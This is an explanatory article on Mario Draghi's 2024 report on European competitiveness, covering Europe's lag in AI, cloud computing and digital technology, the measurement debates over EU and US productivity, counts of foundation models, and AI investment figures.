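# Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's lag in AI, cloud and digital technology

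## The report and its argument about technology

The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), better known as the Draghi report, examines why the economy of the 27-member European Union (EU) has grown more slowly than that of the United States, and what the EU could do about it. Its author, Mario Draghi, is a former president of the European Central Bank and a former prime minister of Italy. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked him to write it in September 2023. The Commission says the request arose from concerns about slowing productivity, demographic change, rising energy costs and tougher global competition, at a time when the shift to clean energy and digital technology required huge investment. It asked for Draghi's "personal vision", so the diagnosis is his and not an official position, although the report uses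 Commission data throughout.

The Commission published the report on 9 September 2024 in two parts. Part A, "A competitiveness strategy for Europe", contains the argument. Part B, "In-depth analysis and recommendations", is far more detailed, with ten chapters on sectors such as energy, cars and defence and five on cross-cutting subjects such as skills and investment. Draghi wants the EU to catch up in innovation, cut carbon emissions without losing its industry and depend less on other countries, and he puts innovation first. His argument about technology is mostly in chapter 2 of Part A ("Closing the innovation gap") and chapter 3.2 of Part B ("Computing and AI"), which covers cloud computing, AI, supercomputers and quantum computers.

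### From the internet to AI

Draghi's argument starts from demography. He expects the EU workforce to shrink by close to 2 million people a year by 2040, so growth will have to come from labour productivity (output per hour worked). EU productivity has risen by 0.7% a year since 2015. At that pace, he writes in Part A, GDP will only hold steady until 2050.

Europe's output per hour rose from 22% of the US level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell back below 80%. Draghi's main explanation is that Europe missed out on the internet, because it founded few of the companies that built the new digital services and its existing companies were slow to use them. He traces part of the slow uptake to patchy basic management, especially in small firms. He argues that if the ICT sector (makers of computers and electronics, plus information and communication services) is excluded, EU productivity grew about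 as fast as America's from 2000 to 2019.

In the 2000s the three US companies that spent most on research and innovation were in cars and pharmaceuticals. In the 2010s they were software and hardware companies, and in the 2020s digital companies. In Europe carmakers have dominated the top three throughout. European companies therefore spend their research money on mature products, where even the best firms now improve slowly, and few new industries emerge to attract that money. Draghi sees a vicious circle of low investment and low innovation. In 2021, by his figures, EU companies spent about half as much on research and innovation as US companies relative to GDP, a gap of around EUR 270 billion.

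### The middle technology trap

Draghi calls this circle the "middle technology trap", a term from a group of economists in Germany, Italy and France who had presented their work in Brussels five months earlier. In *EU Innovation Policy*, Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2024) use it to describe Europe's long specialisation in industries that apply the latest technology without producing it. In the ifo Institute's announcement of *EU Innovation Policy*, the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, a member of the group, called the EU's absence from the top 20 tech companies "ominous".

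The evidence comes from the accounts of the 2,500 companies in the world that spend most on research and development (R&D). Fuest and colleagues sorted the companies' industries into high-tech (such as software, pharmaceuticals, electronics and aerospace), mid-tech (such as cars, chemicals, industrial engineering and telecoms) and the rest. High-tech industries account for 85% of business R&D in the US, while mid-tech industries account for roughly half in the EU. Public R&D is about 0.7% of GDP in both the US and the EU, but business R&D is 2.3% of GDP in the US and 1.2% in the EU.

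They then asked how much of the gap comes from the mix of industries. An economy's R&D intensity, its R&D spending divided by its sales, is the average of its industries' intensities, weighted by their shares of sales. So the US can be ahead because research-heavy industries make up more of its economy, or because its companies spend a larger share of sales on R&D than European companies in the same industry. Before 2013, the mix explained more than 90% of the difference. By 2022 it explained 60%, and the other 40% came from higher US spending within the same industries. This complicates the idea of a trap, because a Europe with America's mix of industries would still have spent a smaller share of sales on R&D than the US in 2022.

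"Trap" describes the pattern well, but it also suggests a mechanism, which the economists have not established. They show that the same companies, mostly automotive, have led EU research for two decades. They doubt that weak competition enforcement explains this, at least recently, and say they did not have time to investigate whether the cause is too little disruptive research or successful lobbying by old companies.

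### Why new companies stay small

Draghi argues that Europe lags because new companies struggle to grow and displace old ones, not because it lacks ideas. Europe filed 17% of the world's patent applications in 2021, compared with 21% for the US, but only about a third of the patented inventions of European universities and research institutes are ever used commercially. Start-ups that begin to grow fast (scale-ups) then face different rules in each member state. According to Part A, there are around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many founders conclude that the US market offers better prospects, raise money from American venture capital funds and expand there.

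Companies that stay behind tend to stay small, which slows the adoption of technology as well as its invention. A large company can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more revenue and has more data for the system to use. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones.

Money and computing power link the internet era to AI. Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training them is expensive, and Draghi cites an estimate that the cost for the most advanced ones had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. In Part B he attributes the strong US position in AI mostly to venture capital and to the size of the "hyperscalers", the three big US cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies develop models themselves or pay partners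 to do it, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Europe had produced no such companies in the internet era, so it had none to develop or fund AI models.

### Capital, skills and a divided market

For AI, cloud and quantum computing together, though "to different degrees", Part B traces the weakness to capital, skills and the fragmented single market.

Draghi describes a chain of funding from research grants and individual "angel" investors through venture capital to lenders and pension funds. In the EU, the later links are weak. Pension funds are small or missing, national capital markets remain partly separate, and prudential rules, which limit the risks that financial institutions may take, restrict funding for innovation.

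Europe produces good technical graduates, but too few of them. Each year it has 845 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per million inhabitants, compared with 1,106 in the US. Many of the best then move overseas for higher salaries.

Draghi cites the fragmented European market more often than any other barrier. Member states apply the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in different ways, and it overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Companies that want to train models struggle to assemble large data sets across borders, and cloud providers face different public procurement rules in each country.

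Draghi does not fully settle whether Europe's venture capital gap comes from a shortage of supply or weak demand. The EU raises just 5% of the world's venture capital funds, against 52% for the US and 40% for China. In Part A, Draghi thinks the causality is "likely more complex" than the usual explanation that European investors are too few or too timid, because companies in a fragmented market have weaker growth prospects and so ask for less money. If he is right, new public funds would achieve little until the single market works. Yet in Part B he writes that generative AI companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany need large investment and cannot get it from EU capital markets, which is a shortage of supply. Both can be true, since developers of large models need far more cash than ordinary start-ups. Draghi does not estimate in either chapter how much of the gap is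 due to supply and how much to demand.

Draghi regards cloud computing as largely lost but is more hopeful about AI and quantum computing. Cloud providers must invest continuously on a vast scale, they sell many services as a bundle, and land and energy cost more in Europe. He thinks it is too late to build general rivals to the hyperscalers and would settle for "sovereign cloud" services, in which EU companies keep control of security and encryption for sensitive data. In AI, he still sees room for Europe to lead in selected segments, above all in applications for industries where it is already strong. He thinks Europe could still build an internationally competitive quantum computing industry because the technology is young.

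### The headline claims

These figures circulated widely, and Euronews (2024) reported the 2% cloud figure on the day the report was published. The table gives the figures as Draghi does. A "unicorn" is a start-up that has reached a valuation of USD 1 billion.

| Subject | Draghi's claim | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Without the tech sector, EU productivity growth over the past twenty years would roughly match that of the US | Part A |
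| AI models | 73% of foundation models since 2017 come from the US and 15% from China | Part B |
| AI investment | Venture capital for AI in 2023 came to USD 8 billion in the EU, 68 billion in the US and 15 billion in China | Part B |
| Cloud | Three US hyperscalers hold over 65% of the European market; the largest European operator holds 2% of the EU market | Part A |
| Digital dependence | The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property | Part B |
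| Large companies | Only four of the world's top 50 tech companies are European | Part A |
| New companies | No EU company worth over EUR 100 billion has started from scratch in the last fifty years | Part A |
| Relocation | 40 of the 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad | Part A |
| Quantum | Companies in the EU attract 5% of global private funding, those in the US 50% | Part A |

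Draghi also credits Europe with considerable strengths, especially its public supercomputers. Through a joint programme that began in 2018, the EU has built machines in six member states, and three of them (Lumi in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain) were among the world's ten fastest when he wrote the report. Scientists had been their main users, and he wants AI start-ups to get far more time on them. Europe also hosts around 22% of worldwide activity in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services, and almost half of the world's makers of service robots are European.

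Europe's strength in semiconductors is equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Part B states that nobody can efficiently produce the most advanced chips without them. But Europe had no factory for chips with features below 22 nanometres, and its AI developers depended on processors from the US company Nvidia. In quantum research, the EU has more than 100,000 people with relevant training and ranks second in the world for patents, but private investors provide little of the funding.

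### Reading the figures

Draghi uses "the EU" and "Europe" interchangeably, though "Europe" can also include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway. Sometimes only the notes clarify which one he means. The figure of 147 unicorns "founded in Europe", for example, comes from a study with "EU unicorns" in its title. The count of robot makers covers "European" companies, but it appears in a passage about the EU's industry and has no list of countries. The distinction matters for claims about AI because a good deal of European AI research is done in the UK.

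The report also uses "the EU" for groups that leave out some member states. Its comparison of output per hour since 1890 covers eleven countries, including Ireland, Portugal and Greece. The breakdown of productivity growth by industry covers ten; it drops those three and adds Denmark and Sweden. A chart of investment leaves out only Ireland.

Part A gives two figures for how far the EU's GDP was below that of the US in 2023, 30% and 12%, because it adjusts for prices in two ways. The 30% gap compares GDP at 2015 prices, which statisticians calculate with a deflator, an index of one country's prices over time used to remove inflation from its output. The 12% gap uses purchasing power parity (PPP), an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. Statisticians recalculate "current" PPPs every year and fix "constant" ones at a single year's prices. Draghi warns in a footnote that both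 adjustments are imperfect and that the gap is not an exact estimate.

Another limitation is the age of the technology figures, most of which date from 2021 to 2023. The figures for the research spending gap and for EU cloud providers' share of their home market are from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the boom in generative AI.

Most of the AI and cloud numbers are also second-hand, from market research companies such as IDC, Statista and PitchBook or from studies that Draghi cites in endnotes, and the report omits some details. For example, Part B puts the share of funding for the *top* AI start-ups worldwide at 61% for US companies and 6% for EU companies, while Part A gives the same percentages for AI start-ups in general.

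### Into EU policy

In January 2025 the European Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, its economic roadmap for the next five years, which it describes as building on Draghi's analysis. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025), prepared by its industry committee, opens with the "over 80%" dependence claim in nearly Draghi's words and gives no source for it. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, a law Draghi had called for under almost the same name in Part B of his report. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanied the proposal.

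## Whether Europe missed the digital revolution

Draghi's case that Europe missed the digital revolution begins with a long productivity series in Part A. The economists Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat built the series, converting each country's output into dollars at 2010 purchasing power parities. In it, European output per hour almost catches up with America's, then falls back from the mid-1990s, when the internet was spreading. The timing alone does not show that missing the digital revolution caused Europe to fall behind, so the case relies heavily on Box 2 of Part A, where Draghi looks at productivity growth by industry.

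### Productivity growth without tech

In Box 2 of the European Commission report, Draghi compares US and EU productivity growth from 2000 to 2019. Excluding the ICT sector, output per hour grew by 0.8% a year in the US and by 0.6% in the ten EU countries with suitable data, which adds up to a difference of about 4% over the whole period.

He then argues that even this gap is close to zero, because productivity across all 27 member states grew 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster than in the ten. This step is doubtful because the extra points appear to describe whole economies, including tech, and he adds them to a figure that excludes tech. They also come from the 17 countries outside the sample, many of them much poorer than the ten. If the 17 produce about a sixth of EU output, their productivity must have grown 1.2 to 1.8 points a year faster than that of the ten.

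Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting machinery and methods that richer ones already use. In *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, the economist Bart van Ark (2026) finds that central and eastern European economies are still catching up with the euro area average. Fast growth in Poland therefore doesn't show that Germany or Italy made good use of the internet. The ten-country figure is a better measure of that, and it puts the US slightly ahead.

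The choice of years also favours Europe. The economists Gordon and Sayed found that US productivity growth sped up between 1995 and 2005 while growth in ten EU countries slowed, and that after 2005 the American lead in growth almost disappeared. Box 2 starts in 2000, so it leaves out half the decade in which the US pulled away. American shops and wholesalers were already gaining a lot from digital technology in the late 1990s. European retailers caught up later, during the period Draghi covers, and he lists retail among the sectors in which the EU did better.

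Draghi adds that from 2013 to 2019 EU productivity outside ICT grew faster than American productivity. The Commission's own economics department, DG ECFIN, is more cautious about this. Its *Sectoral patterns of total factor productivity growth* (2024), a presentation given a month after Draghi's report came out, describes the strong European contribution from wholesale and retail trade in those years as probably cyclical.

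Draghi acknowledges another problem with Box 2, which works in the opposite direction. Removing the ICT sector takes out the companies that make digital technology but leaves in American finance and professional services, which also grew quickly, in part because they used that technology well.

Draghi credits his industry chart to a "forthcoming" paper by four Commission economists. The Commission had published a paper by the same four, *Mid-Tech Europe* (Nikolov, Simons and colleagues, 2024), that July. *Mid-Tech Europe* mainly examines total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that remains after counting additional labour and capital. They find that the US advantage comes from sectors such as services, and that traditional manufacturing still adds to productivity growth in the EU but not in the US. DG ECFIN, presenting this line of work, attributes the US lead both to faster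 growth within high-growth industries and to those industries' larger share of the economy.

### A small tech sector or slow growth everywhere

Those two causes call for different policies. Europe needs more tech companies if its problem is a small tech sector, but a larger sector would help much less if European companies improve more slowly than American ones in the same industry.

A simple formula separates the two. An economy's productivity growth (*g*) is roughly the sum of each sector's share of output (*s*) multiplied by that sector's own growth:

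*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + *s*₃*g*₃

A month after Draghi's report, the British economist Jonathan Haskel (2024) estimated how much the mix of industries matters by combining Europe's growth rates with America's industry shares. His paper, *How much would European productivity growth rise*, uses data for 1997 to 2019 and nine large EU countries. The last column of the table shows the product of his shares and growth rates for America minus the same product for Europe.

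| Sector | US share | US growth per year | EU share | EU growth per year | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics makers | 3% | 12.90% | 2% | 6.43% | 0.26 |
| Information and communication services | 10% | 4.88% | 7% | 3.08% | 0.27 |
| Everything else | 87% | 1.91% | 91% | 1.02% | 0.73 |
| Whole economy, as Haskel gives it | | 2.51% | | 1.25% | 1.26 |

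Haskel concludes that with US industry shares, European growth would rise from 1.25% to 1.57%, closing about 25% of the gap. But his rounded figures give 0.87 × 1.02 + 0.03 × 6.43 + 0.10 × 3.08, or about 1.39%, which would close only 9% of the gap. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded shares would give about 1.43%. The same calculation for the UK gives 2.28%, not the 1.64% he reports, though all his other totals match his inputs to within 0.05 points.

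The 25% figure is therefore unreliable, but correcting it strengthens Haskel's argument, because the mix of industries then matters even less. The opposite experiment keeps Europe's industry shares but uses America's growth rates. This closes more than 80% of the gap, a result that can be reproduced. By Haskel's figures, 58% of the gap arises outside tech.

That is hard to reconcile with Box 2. Haskel finds that US productivity outside tech grew 0.89 points a year faster than Europe's, while Draghi puts the difference at 0.2 points. Haskel's data start three years earlier, but this can't be the main reason, because American productivity outside tech would have had to grow by about 9% a year from 1997 to 2000 to explain the gap between the two US figures.

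A likelier reason is that Draghi and Haskel are measuring different parts of the economy. Draghi's chart includes public administration, health and education, where productivity is hard to measure and measured growth tends to be slow. Haskel doesn't list the industries in "everything else", but tech makes up 13% of his US economy. Van Ark gets 12% for a similar group of industries in the market sector, which excludes those public services. The newsletter outsample, in *Europe's Productivity Debate Needs Better Data*, gets only 8% to 8.5% for the whole US economy. Haskel is therefore probably comparing market sectors. Draghi includes slow-growing public services on both sides, which makes the gap outside tech look smaller.

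More recent data are closer to Haskel's account. Van Ark compared 57 market industries in the euro area and the US from 2018 to 2025, when productivity grew by 0.3% a year in the euro area and 2.4% in the US. Faster American growth within industries explains about 80% of the gap, and differences in industry mix explain about 20%. Industries that produce digital goods and services still explain more than a third of the gap. In programming and information services, productivity grew by 10.3% a year in the US and 1.5% in the euro area. But retail and wholesale trade, professional services and administrative services together explain close to 40% of the gap.

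Van Ark infers that copying America's mix of industries would bring only modest benefits, and that Europe should concentrate on spreading technology through its existing industries. This is reasonable, but he notes that differences inside each of the 57 industries count as "within-industry" growth. An American software giant and a European IT consultancy can belong to the same industry, so some of the 80% could reflect the lack of large European technology firms that Draghi emphasizes.

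### What happens when computers get cheaper

All these growth rates depend on deflators, and in 2026 economists disagreed about whether they can show that one economy is falling behind another. Klein (2026), in *Yes, Living Standards Have Grown Slower in Northwest Europe than in the U.S.*, traces the debate to a February post by the writer Seth Ackerman. In *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, Ackerman notes that the constant-price series put Europe's GDP in 1990 30% above America's, which he finds hard to believe.

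In May the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman took up the argument in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline* and addressed it to Draghi among others. He accepts that European productivity has grown more slowly, but points out that the euro area has not fallen further behind the US when the OECD values each year's output at that year's purchasing power parities (PPPs). By this measure, an hour of work in the euro area produced 86% as much as an hour in the US in 2000, and 87% as much in 2024.

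Both results can be correct. Suppose country A makes 10 computers at $1,000 each and $90,000 worth of other goods, while country B makes no computers and $100,000 worth of other goods. A year later, A makes 20 computers, the price has halved to $500, and nothing else has changed. At the first year's prices, A's output has grown by 10%, from $100,000 to $110,000, and B's has not grown. At each year's own prices, A's computers are worth $10,000 in both years, so A and B still produce the same value. A has become more productive, and buyers in both countries now pay half as much for a computer.

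The 10% figure also depends on which year's prices one uses. At the second year's prices, A's output rises from $95,000 to $100,000, only about 5%. *On the US-EU Debate*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, calls this the index-number problem and concludes that both sides are relying on misleading measures.

The US tech sector resembles country A. Outsample finds that its real output almost quadrupled between 2000 and 2019, while its share of GDP at current prices hardly moved. Krugman thinks competition passes most of the gains on to customers, wherever they live. He compares Europe with the US states outside California. Those states trail California in measured productivity growth by more than Europe trails the US, but Krugman remarks in *Europe's Tech Lag* that Texans do not spend their time worrying about this.

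The comparison works for prices, because Texans and Germans buy much the same software, but it works less well for incomes. Texans can easily move to California, and Americans own most of the shares in Californian companies. *European stagnation is real*, a reply in the economist Luis Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, points out that American households and institutions hold around 60% of US shares, while the median French or Spanish household holds almost none, so tech profits mostly stay in America. Tech companies also raise local pay. If a waiter in San Francisco can retrain as a programmer, restaurants there have to pay more, and nothing similar happens in Germany.

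Krugman answers that wages and profits add up to GDP. If Americans had kept the gains from tech, US output per hour should have pulled away from Europe's at current PPPs, and it has not. The objection therefore holds only if the current-PPP figures are flawed.

### Can a series of PPPs measure growth?

Philippe Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano argue in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity* that purchasing power parities (PPPs) are meant for comparing places at one moment, so stringing together 25 years of them changes the basis of comparison every year. Bergeaud helped build Draghi's long productivity series, and Aghion won the Nobel Prize in 2025.

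In their example, French output per hour has grown by 0.85% a year and American output per hour by 1.93%, measured with national deflators. When output is converted at each year's PPP without removing inflation, the rates are 3.75% and 3.89%. US inflation of about 2% a year raises both rates. The French rate rises by almost another percentage point because the PPP between France and the US has moved further than the two countries' inflation rates would predict. They argue that this extra point gives no information about how much more France produced.

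They estimate the accumulated mismatch since 1995 at about 18 log points, or roughly 20%, and say it is enough to cancel nearly all of the French shortfall. These figures are inconsistent. A shortfall of 1.08 points a year over 29 years is about 31 log points, so a mismatch of 18 would cancel less than three-fifths of it, whereas the annual growth rates imply that the mismatch cancels almost nine-tenths. The mismatch is large on either estimate, but on the lower one France has lost ground even at current PPPs.

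Krugman replied within days in *Europe Versus America*, where he denies ever having said that European productivity is mismeasured. He argues that people use growth rates to compare living standards, a purpose for which they are unsuited, and offers the Netherlands as an example of the absurd results. At constant 2020 prices, US productivity has grown by 1.6% a year and Dutch productivity by 0.6%. Working backwards from those rates implies that Dutch workers were 25% more productive than Americans in 2000. At the prices people actually paid in 2000, they were only slightly ahead, as they are today. Aghion and colleagues respond that they are "quite comfortable" with the conclusion that the Netherlands was well ahead in 2000 and has been losing its lead since.

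Krugman argues that PPPs and deflators disagree because, as in the computer example, America makes more of the goods that are getting cheaper. Aghion and colleagues agree that this is part of the explanation, but they also cite a 2026 note by Robert Inklaar, a specialist in international price comparisons. Inklaar matched similar categories of goods across the two methods and found that a large mismatch remained, which he traced to the particular products that statisticians sample within each category. That suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how statisticians collect prices, and less of it from the economics of tech. Inklaar wrote in an earlier World Bank paper, *Inconsistency between benchmarks*, that economists did not yet understand the problem very well.

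The Penn World Table, an international database, offers a compromise by using PPPs from several benchmark years and filling in the years between with national growth data. Van Ark reports that on this measure euro area output per hour has stayed at around 80% to 90% of the US level since the early 2000s, a steadier path than constant PPPs give. He thinks constant PPPs may have exaggerated the widening of the gap, partly because US statisticians adjust tech prices more aggressively for quality improvements. But like most researchers, he doubts that measurement explains most of the divergence.

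The choice of method matters less for recent years because they are close to the latest PPP benchmark, 2021. Van Ark finds that the gap between the euro area and the US grew from $9 per hour worked in 2018 to $21 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. This is a sign that Europe has recently been falling further behind, even if Krugman's view of the years since 2000 is right.

### Productivity and living standards

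Aghion and colleagues concede that deflators are imperfect and that the exact size of the gap is debatable. Krugman concedes that PPPs are imperfect too, and that Europe's fragmented market holds back its productivity. He still reads the flat line at current PPPs as evidence that Europe is keeping up, while Aghion and colleagues consider it meaningless.

This dispute does not undermine Draghi's claim that Europe produced little of the new technology and that its measured productivity grew more slowly as a result. But he also writes in his foreword that European households "have paid the price in foregone living standards", and productivity growth cannot establish that. A footnote in Part A makes a distinction close to Krugman's, between constant prices, which show growth in volume, and PPPs, which allow a comparison "from the consumer perspective". In Draghi's PPP figures, the gap in GDP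 per person went from 31% in 2002 to 34% in 2023, a much smaller change than his productivity chart shows.

Draghi has better evidence in real disposable income per person, which has grown almost twice as much in the US as in the EU since 2000. Statisticians normally adjust household income for consumer prices, so cheaper computers already count as a gain for Europeans, and Krugman's mechanism can't easily account for the difference. Krugman cites contrary household data, at least for the Netherlands, where average income before adjusting for inflation rose by 3.1% a year from 2000 to 2021, against 3.3% in the US. The most sensible reading seems to be Klein's, that living standards in the richest European countries have probably grown more slowly than in America, but that it is much less clear how the levels compare.

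Krugman worries about Europe's weakness in tech because the US or China could one day cut Europe off from technology it cannot make for itself.

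## Europe's share of AI models and cloud services

The harm such a cut-off could do depends on how much of Europe's AI and cloud computing comes from abroad. Draghi's best-known figure on AI, given in Part A of his European Commission report, is that the US has developed around 70% of the world's foundation models since 2017. Part B gives more precise figures of 73% for the US and 15% for China. It warns that Europe could come to depend entirely on foreign models, both for general use and in industries such as banking, health and cars.

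### Who counted the models

An endnote in Part B credits the figures to a German feasibility study, LEAM's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023). The German AI Association, an industry group, launched the LEAM (Large European AI Models) initiative in 2021 to campaign for European computing infrastructure, including a supercomputing centre in Germany for training AI. Germany's economics ministry then commissioned the association to find out whether the plan was feasible.

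LEAM, which counted the models, also wanted funding to build more of them. That is no reason to reject the count, since LEAM started from an outside dataset that Sevilla and colleagues had published in 2022. It picked out the foundation models and added recent releases, for a total of 125 since the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

Of the 125 models, 73% is about 91 and 15% is about 19, which leaves about 15, or 12%, for all other countries combined. Draghi gives no figure for the EU, but Fraunhofer (2023), a German research organisation with an institute that worked on the study, put Europe's share at less than 2% in its magazine.

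Even that is hard to reconcile with the study, because 2% of 125 is 2.5 and LEAM lists three European models: Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha, GPT-SW3 from Sweden, and BLOOM. A likely explanation is that BLOOM is hard to assign to one country. A French initiative created it with the American company Hugging Face, and a collective from more than 250 institutions trained it on a supercomputer in France.

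LEAM presented its study in January 2023, so its count of models "since 2017" covers little more than five years and stops before the founding of Mistral, now the best-known European developer. Draghi's endnote adds a newer figure from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*: about two thirds of the "notable" machine learning models released in 2023 came from the US. Notable models and foundation models are different categories, so the two figures don't form a trend, but both show the US far ahead.

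### What a count leaves out

A simple count of models gives a poor imitation of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, the same weight as GPT-3 itself. LEAM tried to correct for this by separating breakthroughs from improvements and near copies. All the breakthroughs and most of the improvements came from the US and China. Most models from other countries copied the GPT design and added training data in more languages. LEAM classes Luminous, GPT-SW3 and BLOOM as improvements, but their developers finished them 15 to 24 months after GPT-3 came out. Models from EU countries also tended to be smaller and trained with less computing power. Europe was therefore probably even weaker in early 2023 than its share of the count suggests.

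Europe's dependence on foreign AI comes from which models people use and how easily they could replace them, and a count of models doesn't measure either. One popular American model creates more dependence than fifty that nobody uses. A European company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines depends on the developer much less than a company that rents access.

A year after his report, Draghi (2025) said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that the US produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. He repeated these figures in a speech in Milan in December 2025 (LaPresse, 2025). The EU's share of those 58 models is 5%, but one model more or fewer would change it by almost two points. China's progress is easier to see. Its share of the combined US and Chinese total is 17% in LEAM's count and 27% in Draghi's newer figures. The two counts may use different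 criteria, though, since Draghi refers only to "large" models.

### Would public computers help?

LEAM thinks that a country needs expertise, data and computing infrastructure to develop foundation models, and that the infrastructure had become the bottleneck. Draghi wants AI start-ups to get more time on Europe's public supercomputers, but LEAM, his source for the model count, says attempts to train foundation models on scientific supercomputers have had limited success. With good planning, researchers can use these machines to train another GPT-type model. But they cannot get enough uninterrupted time to try many new designs, which is how the leading laboratories make progress.

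For the same reason, LEAM finds it partly misleading to call for an "AI CERN", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists book CERN's machines for a few very large experiments, while AI laboratories run many experiments almost continuously. The EU's newer plans are closer to what LEAM wanted. In his 2025 speech, Draghi mentioned plans for at least five "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips.

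Draghi writes in Part A that training a next-generation model could soon cost USD 1 billion, and USD 10 billion by the end of the decade. Two days after the report was published, the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel objected in *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024) that EU budgets would soon be unable to cover such sums. Bruegel would rather develop private equity and venture capital. It also sees no need for public money to build the specialised industrial models that Draghi wants, because companies can adapt open models using their own data and much smaller computers, as some already do.

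This argument is good if the aim is to get AI into European factories and hospitals, but weaker if the aim is independence, because companies that adapt open models still rely on others to develop and release them.

### Funding

The table shows Draghi's investment figures and a later comparison from Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*. The start-up shares come from a 2023 paper by Andrea Renda and Pierre-Alexandre Balland for CEPS, a Brussels think tank.

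| Measure | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for AI, 2023 | USD 68 billion | USD 15 billion | USD 8 billion |
| Share of global funding for top AI start-ups | 61% | 17% | 6% |
| Investment in cutting-edge generative AI (OECD estimate) | USD 21.5 billion | not given | EUR 0.2 billion |
| Private investment in AI, part of 2025 | USD 109 billion | USD 5 billion | USD 8 billion |

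American AI companies raised 8.5 times as much venture capital as those in the EU. In cutting-edge generative AI, which includes foundation models, the US invested roughly 100 times as much, according to an OECD estimate that Draghi puts in a footnote. That estimate deserves more attention than it gets, because the EU's USD 8 billion for AI as a whole also includes investment in companies that do little to make Europe less dependent on American models, such as a start-up that uses AI to sort invoices.

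The 2025 figures are for private investment, a broader category than venture capital, so the first and last rows can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The US received 81% of the world total in 2025. The EU had moved into second place, mainly because private investment in China had fallen from its 2018 peak of USD 16 billion.

China attracts less private investment than the EU but produces several times as many large models, partly because much of the money comes from other sources. LEAM notes that the Chinese state provided a large part of the investment behind Wu Dao 2, the country's first big breakthrough, and that companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent develop models in their own laboratories. Google and Meta do the same in the US. Figures for investment in start-ups don't include this spending, and Europe has few technology companies large enough to match it.

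Draghi used Mistral as one example of a company that EU capital markets fail to fund. ASML has since invested in Mistral, and in 2025 Draghi welcomed the investment as a promising sign. A large industrial company can evidently supply some of the money that European funds do not, but Europe has few companies like ASML.

### Adoption and regulation

Europe could also benefit from AI models built elsewhere, and van Ark's work on productivity suggests that using models well may matter more than producing them. Draghi reports that 11% of EU companies use AI, against a target of 75% by 2030.

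The 11% adoption figure is hard to reconcile with Part A of the European Commission report, where 30% of large companies and 7% of small and medium-sized ones had adopted AI in 2023. For the average to be 11%, about one company in six would have to be large, but only a few percent are, so the 2023 average must have been closer to 8%. The endnote for the 11% cites a Commission document from September 2023, so Draghi was probably combining different surveys or years.

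In September 2025 Draghi put AI adoption among small and medium-sized companies at 13% to 21%, at least nearly double the 7% in Part A if the surveys are comparable. He also cited a European Investment Bank finding that European firms are adopting advanced technologies almost as fast as American ones, though from a lower starting point. These findings are more encouraging than the model count, but "advanced technologies" include more than AI, and a company that uses a chatbot for occasional emails may count the same as one that has reorganised its production around AI.

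Draghi also fears that legal uncertainty and extra costs from the GDPR and the AI Act could shut European developers out of early AI innovation. He points to fragmented rules and to the AI Act's additional requirements for general-purpose models above a computing-power threshold that some leading models already exceed.

Bruegel agrees that simpler data protection rules would help, and says simpler copyright rules would too. Draghi hopes computing centres that comply with EU rules will attract start-ups, but Bruegel argues that strict enforcement of copyright and privacy law would make it extremely expensive to collect enough training data.

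### The cloud market

Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet at three levels. Infrastructure as a service provides basic processing and storage, platform as a service adds tools for building and running software, and software as a service supplies finished applications. Part B cites Statista figures covering all three levels, which put the market at EUR 87 billion in 2022 and a forecast EUR 200 billion in 2028. Draghi's chart of the main providers' market shares uses data from another research company, IDC.

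According to Part B, the three American hyperscalers hold 65% of the European cloud market. The share of EU providers fell to under 16% in 2021, and the largest of them, Deutsche Telekom, had 2%. Draghi does not give their earlier share. Their sales may still have grown, because the market was expanding quickly.

The shares may cover a narrower market than the EUR 87 billion figure. If they included finished software, the German company SAP, which sells business applications through the cloud, would probably rank above Deutsche Telekom. Multiplying EUR 87 billion by 2% would therefore not be a reliable way to estimate Deutsche Telekom's sales. Part A adds that the hyperscalers also hold over 65% of the global market, so they are about as dominant in Europe as worldwide, but Europe lacks a large provider of its own.

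Draghi expects the hyperscalers' scale and bundled services to widen the gap. Most EU providers offer only basic infrastructure, and for platform services they generally host or resell the hyperscalers' products. Platforms are more profitable and harder to leave, since a customer who has built software with one provider's tools may have to rewrite it to move. European providers therefore earn less money to invest in their own platforms. Several European alliances, including Gaia-X, have tried to change this, but Draghi calls the results "minimal so far".

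Draghi also blames the high cost of energy and land in Europe. Bruegel replies that American companies pay the same costs when they build data centres in the EU. This argument is convincing for services that must run close to European customers or keep data inside the EU. It is less convincing for work that can run anywhere, such as training an AI model, because a company with data centres on several continents can do that work where electricity is cheap. Even so, energy prices can't explain why European providers lack good platform services, which both Draghi and Bruegel consider their main disadvantage.

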